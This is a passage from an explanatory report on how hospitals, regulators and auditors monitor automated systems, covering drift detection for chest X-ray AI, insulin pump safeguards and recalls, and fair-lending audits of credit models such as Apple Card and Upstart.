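| 7 | 11.6% | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 11.3% | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The alarm sounds in week 6 with a limit of h = 2 and in week 8 with h = 4. No single week reaches two standard deviations above normal, so a rule applied to each week separately would probably have missed the change.

The lower limit is faster but causes more false alarms. If the weekly figures are independent and follow a normal distribution, a limit of 2 gives a false alarm about once every 39 weeks, and a limit of 4 about once every six and a half years. After a lasting rise of one percentage point, the chart takes an average of about four weeks to signal with a limit of 2 and about eight with a limit of 4. During the four extra weeks, the software would clear about 40 more X-rays than before the rise.

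If each chart gives one false alarm every 39 weeks, staff at a hospital running 20 charts would have to investigate one about every two weeks, and they might soon stop taking alarms seriously. With the higher limit, they would face one about every four months. A hospital could therefore choose a low limit for the few changes that could kill someone and a higher one for the rest.

The alarm also doesn't show the cause. A new screening clinic may have brought in healthier patients, in which case the software should be clearing more images, or a software update may have made it too lenient. The quickest way to find out is to have a radiologist reread a sample of the images cleared since the rise began.

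### Late outcomes and small groups

A hospital can get ground truth for X-rays within a few days if a radiologist rereads a weekly sample. For sepsis, staff have to wait for the outcome of the patient's stay, which treatment may have changed. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose real-time tracking of the AUC, a measure of how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. For a sepsis alert, hospitals can track the AUC only with a delay, and they need to correct it for the effect of treatment.

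A system can perform acceptably on average but poorly for a particular group. Conteh and colleagues cite an emergency triage system that was right for 78.5% of adults but only 67.1% of children. Nash and colleagues mention studies in which chest X-ray software was less sensitive for patients from ethnic minorities.

Small groups need their own samples here too, and a hospital that checks many groups should expect false alarms. If it tests 20 groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have a problem when none does.

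### FAMOS: monitoring without ground truth

The Federated AI Monitoring Service, FAMOS, combines several of these methods. Patient data stay at each hospital, and the service shares only aggregated results. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at two NHS organisations with two commercial chest X-ray programs. The test was a simulation with old images, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

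To monitor inputs, the service converts each image into a set of numbers and looks for unusual combinations. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site, and 90% of those had quality problems, such as poor positioning. That would help staff decide which X-rays to repeat. However, the number of flagged images means little, because the researchers derived the cut-off from the 90th percentile of the same images, so about a tenth would exceed it whatever their quality.

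Luis and colleagues monitored the software's outputs with a CUSUM chart that allows for each patient's age and sex. For each result, the chart adds a log-likelihood ratio to a running sum. The ratio compares how likely the result is if the odds of a positive finding have doubled with how likely it is if the software is behaving as before. A positive result adds more when it is less expected, so an enlarged heart reported in a young woman raises the sum more than the same finding in an old man. If the expected probability of a finding is 10%, a positive result adds ln(2/1.1), or about 0.60. At 40%, it adds ln(2/1.4), or about 0.36. Negative results lower the sum. They used a second chart to detect a halving of the odds.

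Luis and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each finding to set alarm limits with a false alarm risk of about 5%. Most findings remained stable, but the charts signalled drift in three for one program and in one for the other. The researchers acknowledge that some of these signals may be due to chance, because they ran many charts without correcting for the number of charts. Forty charts, for example, would produce two false alarms on average.

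The service also tracked how often readers accepted the software's results over ten sessions. At one site, agreement didn't change. At the other, it rose from about 70% to 83%, as estimated from the statistical model. This could be growing automation bias, or readers could have learned when the software is reliable. The study had no ground truth to distinguish the two. A hospital that saw such a rise should therefore test readers on some cases where the software is known to be wrong.

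New data appeared on the dashboard after an average of 20 seconds, but this does not show how quickly the service would detect a failing model. The most direct test would have been to introduce known faults, which the researchers did not do. They also lost the raw monitoring data from the second site because the platform deleted them after 30 days. A slow decline can take longer than that to notice, and an investigator would need the earlier data to find out when it began.

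### What Mayo Clinic's monitoring caught

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mayo Clinic's monitoring of AI in routine use. The clinic's radiology department has introduced 17 algorithms of its own, which together run over 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs, measure them or process images, and people review the results of all 17.

Staff receive automated alerts each day about crashes and high memory use. Every week, the team looks at how often each algorithm runs, how often it fails, and whether the scans or patients have changed. Once a year, it reviews each algorithm in depth and asks users for feedback.

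The weekly counts quickly exposed two problems. An algorithm that traces nerve fibres in brain scans had stopped running because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the system no longer sent them to it. A prostate algorithm also stopped running after a change in the technical infrastructure, and the team retired it because an alternative was already available. Before systematic monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

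An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024. Specialists reported individual failures, but each looked different. Only the annual review showed that the failures came from very large images and thin slices, which new CT scanners often produced. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to outline the arteries themselves, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

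Simple counts were enough for most of these valuable discoveries, but all of them involved software that produced no result. Cook and colleagues write that a person is needed to notice when an algorithm runs successfully but produces a wrong result. For three algorithms, specialists correct the outlines, and the team compares the corrected versions with the originals to study the errors. Mayo would lose that evidence if it removed the human reviewers, as would a radiology department if software reported X-rays on its own.

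### How many hospitals monitor their models

Conteh and colleagues write that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. They took the figure from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed an American Hospital Association survey. The federal health IT office (ONC)'s more detailed breakdown of the same survey shows that the figure has a narrower meaning.

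The percentage covers only hospitals that use predictive AI, which was 71% of all hospitals in 2024. Of these, 79% monitored or evaluated at least some of their models after introduction (58% did so for all or most models and 20% for some or a few, with the difference due to rounding). Another 18% answered "don't know", so only about 3% reported no monitoring. It is worrying if a hospital's head of IT, who typically completed the survey, doesn't know whether anyone monitors its models.

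Roughly 41% of all US hospitals, including those without predictive AI, monitored all or most of their models. The figure is approximate because ONC excluded missing answers. About half of the hospitals did not respond to the survey. ONC weighted the results to compensate, but hospitals with poor monitoring may have been less willing to answer for reasons that weighting cannot correct.

Even the 58% may overstate how closely hospitals watch their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that respondents indicated what proportion of their predictive AI the hospital had evaluated with its own data. A hospital with weekly control charts and one that reviewed each model once could give the same answer. Conteh and colleagues add that most hospitals that monitored their AI lacked continuous drift detection. That may well be true, but the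 answers to this question cannot establish it.

Hospitals have since started using AI for more tasks. Richwine and colleagues report that in the 2025 survey, 70% of hospitals used it to predict inpatients' health or risks and 55% to help interpret medical images. Small and independent hospitals adopt AI less often, and ONC found that they were less likely to check it for accuracy and bias with local data. They probably have the greatest need for a shared service such as FAMOS, since few could employ a team like Mayo's.

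### What the FDA expects after authorisation

The FDA had authorised over 1,451 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh and colleagues. After authorisation, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. The agency can also order formal surveillance studies for some devices. But reports of individual harm are a weak way to find bad software. Nash and colleagues note that people report few problems with medical devices, and a patient with a wrongly cleared X-ray may not know about the error for months.

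The FDA has also created predetermined change control plans, for which it issued guidance in December 2024. Ordinarily, a manufacturer may need new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device. In one of these plans, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will make and test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, it could obtain permission to retrain its software on images from new scanners if sensitivity stays above 99% on a fixed set of test images.

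These plans make it easier to repair a model, but somebody must first notice that it needs repair. Al-Horani and Tadesse argue that the plans suit foreseeable changes better than the unpredictable drift that occurs in hospitals. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encouraged manufacturers to include performance monitoring plans in their applications, but its guidance documents only recommend measures.

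The FDA's expectations fall mainly on manufacturers, but the hospital holds the images and patient records and knows when it has replaced a scanner. A purchase contract should therefore require the hospital to share the data the manufacturer needs and the manufacturer to announce every update. It should also state who rereads the sampled X-rays, how long the monitoring data are kept, and who can switch the software off.

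## Insulin pumps that dose themselves

Many insulin pumps now use software that decides every few minutes how much insulin to deliver, without approval from a doctor or the wearer. A hospital can switch off its chest X-ray software and send every image to a radiologist, but people with type 1 diabetes have no such simple substitute for a pump, because their bodies make little or no insulin and going without it can kill them. The first pump to choose doses itself reached the market in 2016, according to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, so medicine has about ten years of experience with the technology.

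### From reading to dose

A sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and sends the reading to a controller, which is software on the pump or a phone. The controller predicts where glucose is heading, and the pump delivers more or less insulin accordingly. Most systems do this about every five minutes and predict 30 to 60 minutes ahead (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026, *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*). The systems adjust the basal rate, a slow background supply, and many also give a bolus, a larger single dose, when glucose is too high. On nearly all systems, wearers still have to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

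Most of these controllers use algorithms designed by engineers, not models trained on data. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes three types. Model predictive control simulates how glucose will respond to food and insulin and picks the dose accordingly. Proportional-integral-derivative control sets the dose based on how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been away from the target and how fast it is changing. Fuzzy logic follows rules that imitate experienced clinicians. Some systems adapt their settings to the wearer over time.

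*An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* gives the formula for a simple research controller. In units of insulin per hour, it can be written as

delivery = k × (e + 90 × g) + basal rate + any bolus

Here e is the distance above the target in mg/dL, g is the change in glucose per minute, and k is the wearer's total daily insulin divided by 2,250. For someone who uses 45 units a day, k is 0.02. If their glucose is 50 mg/dL above target and rising by 1 mg/dL a minute, the controller adds 2.8 units an hour. If their glucose is falling at the same speed, the controller subtracts 0.8 units an hour, so a basal rate of 0.9 drops to 0.1 even though their glucose is still high. An engineer can check this calculation by hand, which is impossible with a large neural network.

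The case is still relevant to AI, because the main safeguards limit the dose whatever kind of software calculated it. Researchers are also adding machine-learned components. The paper with this formula proposes a learned bolus calculator, and *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* describes a model for detecting meals the wearer forgot to enter. If the model estimates the probability of a missed meal at above 0.86, a phone app suggests a dose.

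### Limits, suspension and fallback

Dose limits are hard blocks, like those trading firms place on orders. Control-IQ, a controller sold by the American pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care, uses the wearer's total daily insulin to set the minimum and maximum delivery, according to *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems*. The limits therefore depend on someone entering the right total.

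The controller also has to account for active insulin, the part of earlier doses that is still working. Otherwise it would keep dosing for the same high reading before the first dose had taken effect. The research controller above has a ceiling on active insulin. As the estimated amount approaches the ceiling, a safety layer raises the glucose target, which makes the controller suspend delivery.

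The controller reduces or suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose. Prediction is important because the pump can't take back insulin it has already delivered. Some systems also stop insulin at a fixed glucose reading, which users of Diabeloop's DBLG1 can set between 3.3 and 4.7 mmol/L (about 59 to 85 mg/dL), according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*.

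When the system fails, for instance after losing the sensor signal for too long, it returns to a preset basal rate. A kill switch that stopped all insulin would be dangerous if nobody noticed. But the preset rate is safe only if it suits the wearer. According to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, a poorly set rate can cause persistently high or low glucose, since basal insulin makes up about 30% to 50% of the daily total.

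Switching between modes can also go wrong. FDA rules require manufacturers to show that therapy stays safe when devices lose contact and reconnect, according to Innolitics' *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller*. In 2025, Tandem found that one software version could miscalculate the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if the reading before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025).

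The last safeguard is an alarm, which depends on the wearer to respond.

### A night with a false reading

Suppose a woman is asleep with a steady glucose of 120 mg/dL when her sensor starts to read 60 mg/dL too high. The controller's target is 110 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL. The pump can give at most one unit of extra insulin every half hour, and it suspends delivery if it predicts a reading below 70 mg/dL. These settings are hypothetical.

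| Time | True glucose | Sensor reading | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 120 | 180 | Calculates 1.4 extra units; the dose limit cuts this to 1 |
| 2:30 | 115 | 175 | Calculates 1.3 units, subtracts 0.9 still active and gives 0.4 |
| 4:00 | 80 | 140 | Gives no extra insulin, because 0.6 units are still active |
| 6:00 | 50 | 110 | Records glucose exactly on target |

The dose limit acts first and the allowance for active insulin second, but they only spread the 1.4 units over half an hour. The pump never suspends insulin, because the reading stays far above 70. With this error, her true glucose would have to fall to 10 before the sensor read 70, so a low-glucose alarm set at 70 wouldn't help. The pump also doesn't return to the preset rate, because the sensor is still sending a steady signal.

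A stricter limit of 0.8 units for the whole night would have left her at 80 mg/dL, but it would undertreat her on a night when her glucose really was 300 and she needed 3.8 units. Asking her to approve each correction would not help much more. According to Innolitics, the phone-based controller Tidepool Loop requires users to confirm correction boluses, but a sleepy user would probably judge the dose by the same false reading.

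To find the error, someone needs information that doesn't come from the sensor. A finger-prick test would reveal it, but few people at home test their blood at 4 a.m. if the display looks normal. Symptoms such as sweating might wake her. *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients* describes a small hospital trial in which scheduled finger-prick tests exposed a sensor that was reading 75 to 175 mg/dL too low.

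In September 2024, the FDA announced a recall of certain FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors that could read too high, with two reported injuries, according to the American College of Physicians' *Recall, expanded indication for different CGMs* (2024).

### What automation adds

Despite this weakness, there is strong evidence that automated delivery helps. Galeano and colleagues describe the iDCL trial, which randomised 168 people aged 14 to 71 to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without closed-loop control. Over six months, the Control-IQ group spent about 2.6 more hours a day (11 percentage points) with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. An analysis of 12 randomised trials found a similar gain and no significant increase in severe hypoglycaemia (glucose so low that the person needs help) or in diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening result of too little insulin.

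Older people benefit too. Galeano and colleagues report that automation reduced the risk of severe hypoglycaemia by 84% in five trials with 482 participants. In one trial of people aged 65 to 86, time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell from about 37 minutes a day to 23. In another, most of the improvement came overnight, when the wearer is least able to adjust the dose. But trials have included few frail patients, who may find an alarm or a failed pump harder to handle.

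### Two recalls that spared the algorithm

Tandem released version 2.7 of its iPhone app on 12 February 2024. The app could crash, and the phone would restart it repeatedly. The extra Bluetooth traffic from these restarts drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 85,863 affected devices in the United States, with 224 reported injuries and no deaths by 15 April. Tandem's first correction didn't fully solve the problem, so the company released another on 20 August.

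The dosing algorithm worked throughout, so testing it more thoroughly would not have prevented the injuries. An ordinary clinical trial probably would not have revealed the fault either. At one reported injury per 383 devices, there would have been only about a one in three chance of at least one injury occurring in a trial of 168 people.

In November 2025, Abbott recalled glucose sensors that read too low. A falsely low reading can lead people to eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin, and will cause an automated controller to hold insulin back. The recall covered about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. HealthDay reported that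 none of the deaths occurred in the United States. The totals include people who dose by hand, so we can't tell from them how many injuries involved automated pumps.

Abbott (2025) said that its internal testing had identified the fault and that it had resolved the manufacturing problem. But by 14 November, ten days before it wrote to customers, Abbott had counted 736 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to an early alert from the FDA. The reports helped measure the harm, but Abbott warned customers too late to protect these patients.

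### Leaking pods in 2026

Insulet's Omnipod 5 is a disposable pump, or pod, that sticks to the skin. In March 2026, the company began recalling pods with a small tear in the internal tubing, which let insulin leak inside the device. By 17 April, it had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*. Some leaks triggered no alarm, so the agency told users not to rely only on alarms. The controller might respond to rising glucose by increasing the dose, but some of the extra insulin could leak as well, and a pump that tracks only what it has pushed out can't measure how much reaches the body.

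Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports that Insulet announced a separate correction in May for about 7 million pods that could leak insulin outside the device. Around 60% had already been used or had expired. The company knew of 24 serious cases.

### A supervisor who is asleep

The person who has to respond to the pump's alarms is asleep for about a third of the day, and low glucose can also leave them confused or hard to wake. Galeano and colleagues add that hearing loss, poor eyesight and cognitive decline can make the technology harder for older people to use, and some depend on a carer.

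Frequent alarms cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding because most alarms turn out not to matter. If a pump wakes someone for good reason on 7 nights a year and needlessly on 36, about five out of six awakenings are unnecessary. The manufacturer could halve the false alarms by having the pump wait until a low reading has lasted 15 minutes, but that would delay every real alarm. Some wearers will silence the alarm, removing the last safeguard.

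False alarms can cause direct harm, as they did with Tandem's Mobi insulin pump. Certain pumps sounded alarms for blockages that didn't exist and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America (2026), which cited the FDA. Suspending insulin is sensible when glucose is low, but a user who sleeps through a false blockage alarm gets no insulin until she wakes.

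An earlier Mobi fault involved the motor that vibrates to alert the wearer. The software could falsely detect a failure in this motor, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*. The pump then stopped delivering insulin. MedTech Dive reported four serious injuries. Continuing insulin delivery at the preset rate while sounding an alarm might have been safer.

Still, people without automation also have to manage their glucose at night, usually with more work. Galeano and colleagues cite studies in which automated delivery reduced fear of hypoglycaemia and distress among carers. Sleep also improved in a pilot study of 15 older adults. Automation may therefore reduce the overall burden, even though the wearer still has to deal with the remaining alarms.

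### What reports and pump data can show

Manufacturers and the FDA learn about many failures from adverse-event reports, which serve as a retrospective audit but give an incomplete count. When the Omnipod 5 recall began in March, Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks* reported 18 serious cases, and five weeks later the count was 476. Insulet had added more production lots to the recall, and the publicity probably prompted people to report earlier problems, so the increase doesn't show that the pods were becoming more dangerous.

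Counting injuries per pod can also mislead. RegDataLab (2026), which republishes FDA records, lists 1,240,115 pods in that recall, or about one reported injury per 2,600 pods. But each pod lasts up to three days, so a wearer uses about 120 a year. At that rate, someone who used only affected pods would face a risk of nearly 5% a year. The true risk could be higher, because many of the recalled pods were never used and some injuries go unreported.

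Pumps also keep detailed records. Tandem's Mobi uploads pump and therapy data to the company's cloud platform, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*. Galeano and colleagues report that 8,542 older users in another manufacturer's database had glucose in range 78.4% of the time and low 0.9% of the time. Such data can reveal shutdowns, long suspensions and unusual doses across thousands of people without anyone filing a report.

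But the glucose values come from the same sensors that guide the doses. In the example above, the uploaded record would show that the woman reached her target by morning, when her glucose was dangerously low. Manufacturers could look for such errors by comparing sensor readings with finger-prick results for each production lot. Analysts should count large disagreements rather than rely on averages, because if 1% of the sensors in a lot read 60 mg/dL too high, the lot's average would rise by only 0.6 mg/dL.

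The sooner an audit finds a fault, the fewer people the fault affects. When Tandem discovered the defect in how its pumps' software handled sensor gaps, the FDA's record listed only 85 affected Mobi pumps, though t:slim X2 pumps with the same software version had the defect too. The day after starting the recall, the company phoned the customers and told them to turn off automated dosing. Later that year, it found another defect that could trigger an unexpected correction bolus in pumps paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor. That recall covered 122,958 units across the two models, according to PlainRecalls, another site that republishes FDA records.

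## Auditing credit decisions for error and discrimination

Regulators and lenders rely mainly on audits of past credit decisions because errors and unfair treatment are hard to detect when each decision is made. The wearer of an insulin pump can discover a wrong dose within hours, but a lender may wait months or years to learn whether it should have made a loan. Unfair treatment is hard to see in a single case because neither a refused applicant nor an employee who checks one application at a time knows how the lender treated similar people. An auditor needs about 1,500 applicants from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a lender approves 60% of one and 55% of the other.

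American fair-lending law has traditionally recognised two kinds of discrimination, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022). Disparate treatment is the deliberate use of a characteristic such as race or sex, or of a close proxy for it. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy produces worse results for one group. Such a policy can be illegal if the lender could meet the same business need in a less discriminatory way.

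### New York's investigation of Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, made the lending decisions. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. The bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits within days.

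According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. It analysed the data with regression, a statistical method that can compare the results of men and women while holding factors such as income and debt constant. It also read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained.

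The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no violation of fair-lending law. Goldman Sachs could explain its decision for every person who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

This is good evidence against the claim that the bank held women to a stricter standard, but the department did not publish the regression results, so outsiders can't check which factors it held constant or how small a difference it could have detected. A regression that holds credit history constant also can't show whether credit history itself puts some groups at a disadvantage. The department acknowledged that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination. It noted that payday lenders typically don't report repaid loans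 to credit agencies, while unpaid loans frequently appear on credit reports. These borrowers can therefore lower their scores by defaulting but usually can't raise them by repaying.

The department did criticise the card's customer service. Customers initially had to wait six months to appeal their credit terms, and staff couldn't explain the limits to them.

### What an adverse-impact ratio shows

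The adverse-impact ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, with no adjustment for creditworthiness. If a lender approves 60% of the comparison group and 42% of the protected group, the ratio is 0.70. As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning. Relman Colfax used a stricter threshold of 0.90 for loans, which would require this lender to approve at least 54% of the protected group.

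A low ratio does not prove that the lender treats similar people differently. Suppose it approves 90% of applicants with strong credit records and 30% of those with weak ones, whichever group they belong to:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong records | 450 of 500 approved | 180 of 200 approved |
| Weak records | 150 of 500 approved | 240 of 800 approved |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

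A regression that holds credit records constant would find no difference between the groups, even though the ratio is 0.70, because it tests only whether the lender applies its criteria equally. The ratio measures how much those criteria disadvantage one group. An auditor who finds a low ratio then has to ask whether the lender needs these criteria. If many applicants with weak records have repaid payday loans, a measure that counted those repayments might predict default just as well and let the lender approve more of these applicants.

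The ratio also depends on the overall approval rate. A gap of 18 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.70 at approval rates of 60% and 42%, but 0.80 at 90% and 72%. In small samples, the gap may be due to chance. If each group has only 50 applicants and the observed approval rates are 60% and 42%, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the lender's true approval rates were equal. The ratio also leaves out people who never applied, so a lender that advertises only to wealthy customers may appear fair.

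Auditors often have to estimate which group an applicant belongs to. Relman Colfax did so in its audit and left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

For interest rates, the firm used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the groups pay average rates of 20% and 18% and the standard deviation is eight percentage points, the result is 0.25, below the firm's threshold of 0.30.

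### The search for a less discriminatory model at Upstart

Upstart runs a lending platform whose AI model uses data on applicants' education as well as their finances. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center argued that using such data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this but reached an agreement with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor.

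The monitor had much better access than outside researchers usually get, including applicant data, loan outcomes and the means to retrain the model. It tested whether any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, and found no evidence of one. But an AI model can combine several harmless-looking variables into a proxy for race, and the test couldn't detect such combinations. The monitor also found that the adverse-impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, but did not publish the exact figure.

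The monitor then searched for an alternative model that would narrow this gap while predicting about as well:

1. It removed different combinations of variables, using an optimisation program to find promising ones.
2. It adjusted the model's settings and retrained it.
3. It measured each new model's prediction error and the approval and pricing gaps between groups.
4. It rejected models that performed meaningfully worse or created substantial new gaps for other groups.

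Such a search can succeed because variables often contain overlapping information. If an applicant's own repayment history already provides most of the predictive information in their choice of college, removing the college variable may reduce accuracy only slightly but change who gets approved.

Most of the alternatives failed, but two remained of interest. The monitor called them Model 2 and Model 4 and compared them with Upstart's existing model:

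| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse-impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The error points come from a confidential measure that combines the risks of default and early repayment. For default alone, Model 2 predicted as well as the existing model. The profit estimates are probably too pessimistic, because they assume the existing model's predictions are exactly right. The monitor's analysis suggested that the existing model overestimates defaults, so some of the additional borrowers would be safer than it predicts.

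### The dispute over accuracy

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. The parties then reached an impasse over how accurate future alternative models would have to be before Upstart should adopt them, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

Both methods begin by testing the models repeatedly on data held back from training. The monitor calculated how much the existing model's average error might vary by chance, a standard error of 10 points. It would accept a less discriminatory model if its error was no more than 10 points higher than the existing model's. Upstart compares the two models directly on the same test data and wants the alternative to be at least as accurate.

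The two methods can produce opposite results. Suppose the existing model's errors on five sets of test data are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 points, and the alternative's are 2 to 4 points higher each time, or 3 on average. That 3-point increase is smaller than the standard error of the existing model's average, about 3.5 points, so the alternative passes the monitor's test. Upstart would reject it because its error was higher on all five sets.

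Upstart's method is better at establishing that one model is less accurate than another, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The monitor found some evidence that small differences may not last. One alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The comparison was imperfect because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose which variables to remove.

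The monitor's range is not a good measure of how much a loss of accuracy matters either. With 15 sets of test data instead of 5, the range would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, but a given loss of accuracy would have cost lenders the same amount. It would be better for a lender to decide before the search how much accuracy or profit it is willing to lose. According to the monitor, some lenders already tolerate a drop of up to 5% in an accuracy score before they rebuild a model. They would struggle to argue that the same drop is unacceptable when it makes lending fairer.

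The choice of rule largely determines whether the search has any effect. Developers optimise the existing model for accuracy, so a less discriminatory alternative will often be slightly less accurate. The monitor warned that a lender insisting on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt one. Upstart maintained that its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

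Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every model update and searches for alternatives when the ratio falls below 0.90. But it planned to use its most advanced search method mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost.

### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

Upstart voluntarily opened its model to a monitor. Earnest, a student loan company, was investigated by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had never tested its models for disparate impact. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the case, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

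The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes what the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office found in the company's models, policies and internal messages. Until September 2017, the model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The office alleged that this made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. A second model was designed at least partly to replicate earlier decisions, so it could have repeated their faults. The document gives no approval rates, so readers can't calculate the gap in approvals between these groups.

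Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, without assessing whether they could repay. A simple rule like this can affect more people than a subtle flaw in a model, and an auditor can find it by reading the code. The office announced in a press release that Earnest will stop both practices, but according to the dates in the settlement document, both had already ended.

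Human involvement had not made Earnest's lending process safer. Until 2018, staff could override the model's approvals and interest rates, but the company had no written policy on exceptions and did not routinely record them. Some applicants with similar finances received different results, and staff sometimes gave better terms to people with prestigious jobs, such as those at top law firms. An audit of the model alone would have missed these decisions.

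The settlement requires annual fair-lending tests, and additional tests after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must also keep a record of each automated decision for four years, including the data the model used, its prediction and the result. An auditor can use these records to reconstruct why the company refused someone, but not to determine whether that person would have repaid.

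### Hidden outcomes of refused applicants

If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 default, it knows that the default rate among approved borrowers is 5%, but not what the rate would have been among the 400 it rejected.

This gap can make a model's mistakes permanent. Suppose a model wrongly rates graduates of a small college as high-risk and refuses them all. None of them can prove it wrong by repaying, so the next model's training data will contain no evidence of the error. The decision changes the record later used to judge it, as early treatment does when it saves a sepsis patient.

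The problem affected the Upstart audit too. The monitor could test alternative models only on loans that Upstart had already approved, so it couldn't measure their main potential advantage, which was finding good borrowers among the people Upstart refused.

Default rates among approved borrowers provide some indirect evidence of discrimination. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, the members it approves should default less often. But a group with many very safe borrowers will have a low default rate even if the standard is the same for everyone. An auditor should therefore compare the default rates of borrowers who only just qualified.

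### Approving some applicants at random

The most direct way for a lender to learn about refused applicants is to lend to a few of them. It can approve a small random share of those just below its cut-off and see how many repay. Because the lender picks them at random, their repayment rate is a fair estimate of the rate for everyone in that range.

Suppose a lender earns $400 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $3,600 on each default. It breaks even at a default rate of 10%, so it normally refuses anyone with a higher predicted risk. Each year, 10,000 applicants have a predicted risk between 10% and 15%, but the lender approves 200 of them at random.

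If 25 of the 200 default, about as many as the model predicts, the lender loses $20,000, or $100 per loan. If only 12 default, it makes $32,000 and learns that the model was probably too strict. The estimated default rate would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5% to 10%. At 6%, lending to the other 9,800 applicants would have earned about $1.6 million.

A sample of 200 is too small to check the model's accuracy for minorities. If 30 of the borrowers belong to one group and all of them repay, the group's true default rate could still be nearly 10%. For a more precise estimate, the lender would have to approve a larger share of that group or combine several years of results. The lender would also learn nothing about applicants far below the cut-off, where experiments would cost more.

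Borrowers who default are also harmed, because they damage their credit records. Keeping the loans small limits the harm to both sides. Goldman Sachs did this in a related programme for Apple Card applicants with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have refused. They could share their history as Apple customers, and those who qualified received a credit limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data did not improve its predictions. Because it did not choose these borrowers at random, it could learn little from their repayment records about the applicants it still refused.

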